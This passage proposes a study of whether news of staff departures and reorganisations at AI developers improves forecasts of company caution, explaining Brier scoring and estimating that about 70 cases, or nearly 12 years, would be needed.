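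To test whether staffing news improves forecasts, researchers could ask two groups of forecasters the same questions. Both would see the companies' policies, test results and incidents, but only one would also see news of departures, transfers and reorganisations. Researchers could then compare the groups' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the group with staffing news did no better, that would suggest the news added nothing useful to the other information.

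The questions should cover quiet periods as well as crises, and staffing changes that attracted no headlines. Some forecasts could be conditional, such as the chance that a company delays a model in the next six months if no developer reports a serious incident. Embedded assessors could also help by confirming that a pause took place, since outsiders currently have to rely on the company's account.

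Even a well-designed test would take a long time. Suppose researchers used staffing news to predict whether a company would become more or less cautious, and were right 65% of the time. They would need about 70 independent cases for an 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from coin-flipping at the usual 5% significance level. With six leading developers and one suitable staffing change at each per year, collecting those cases would take almost 12 years.
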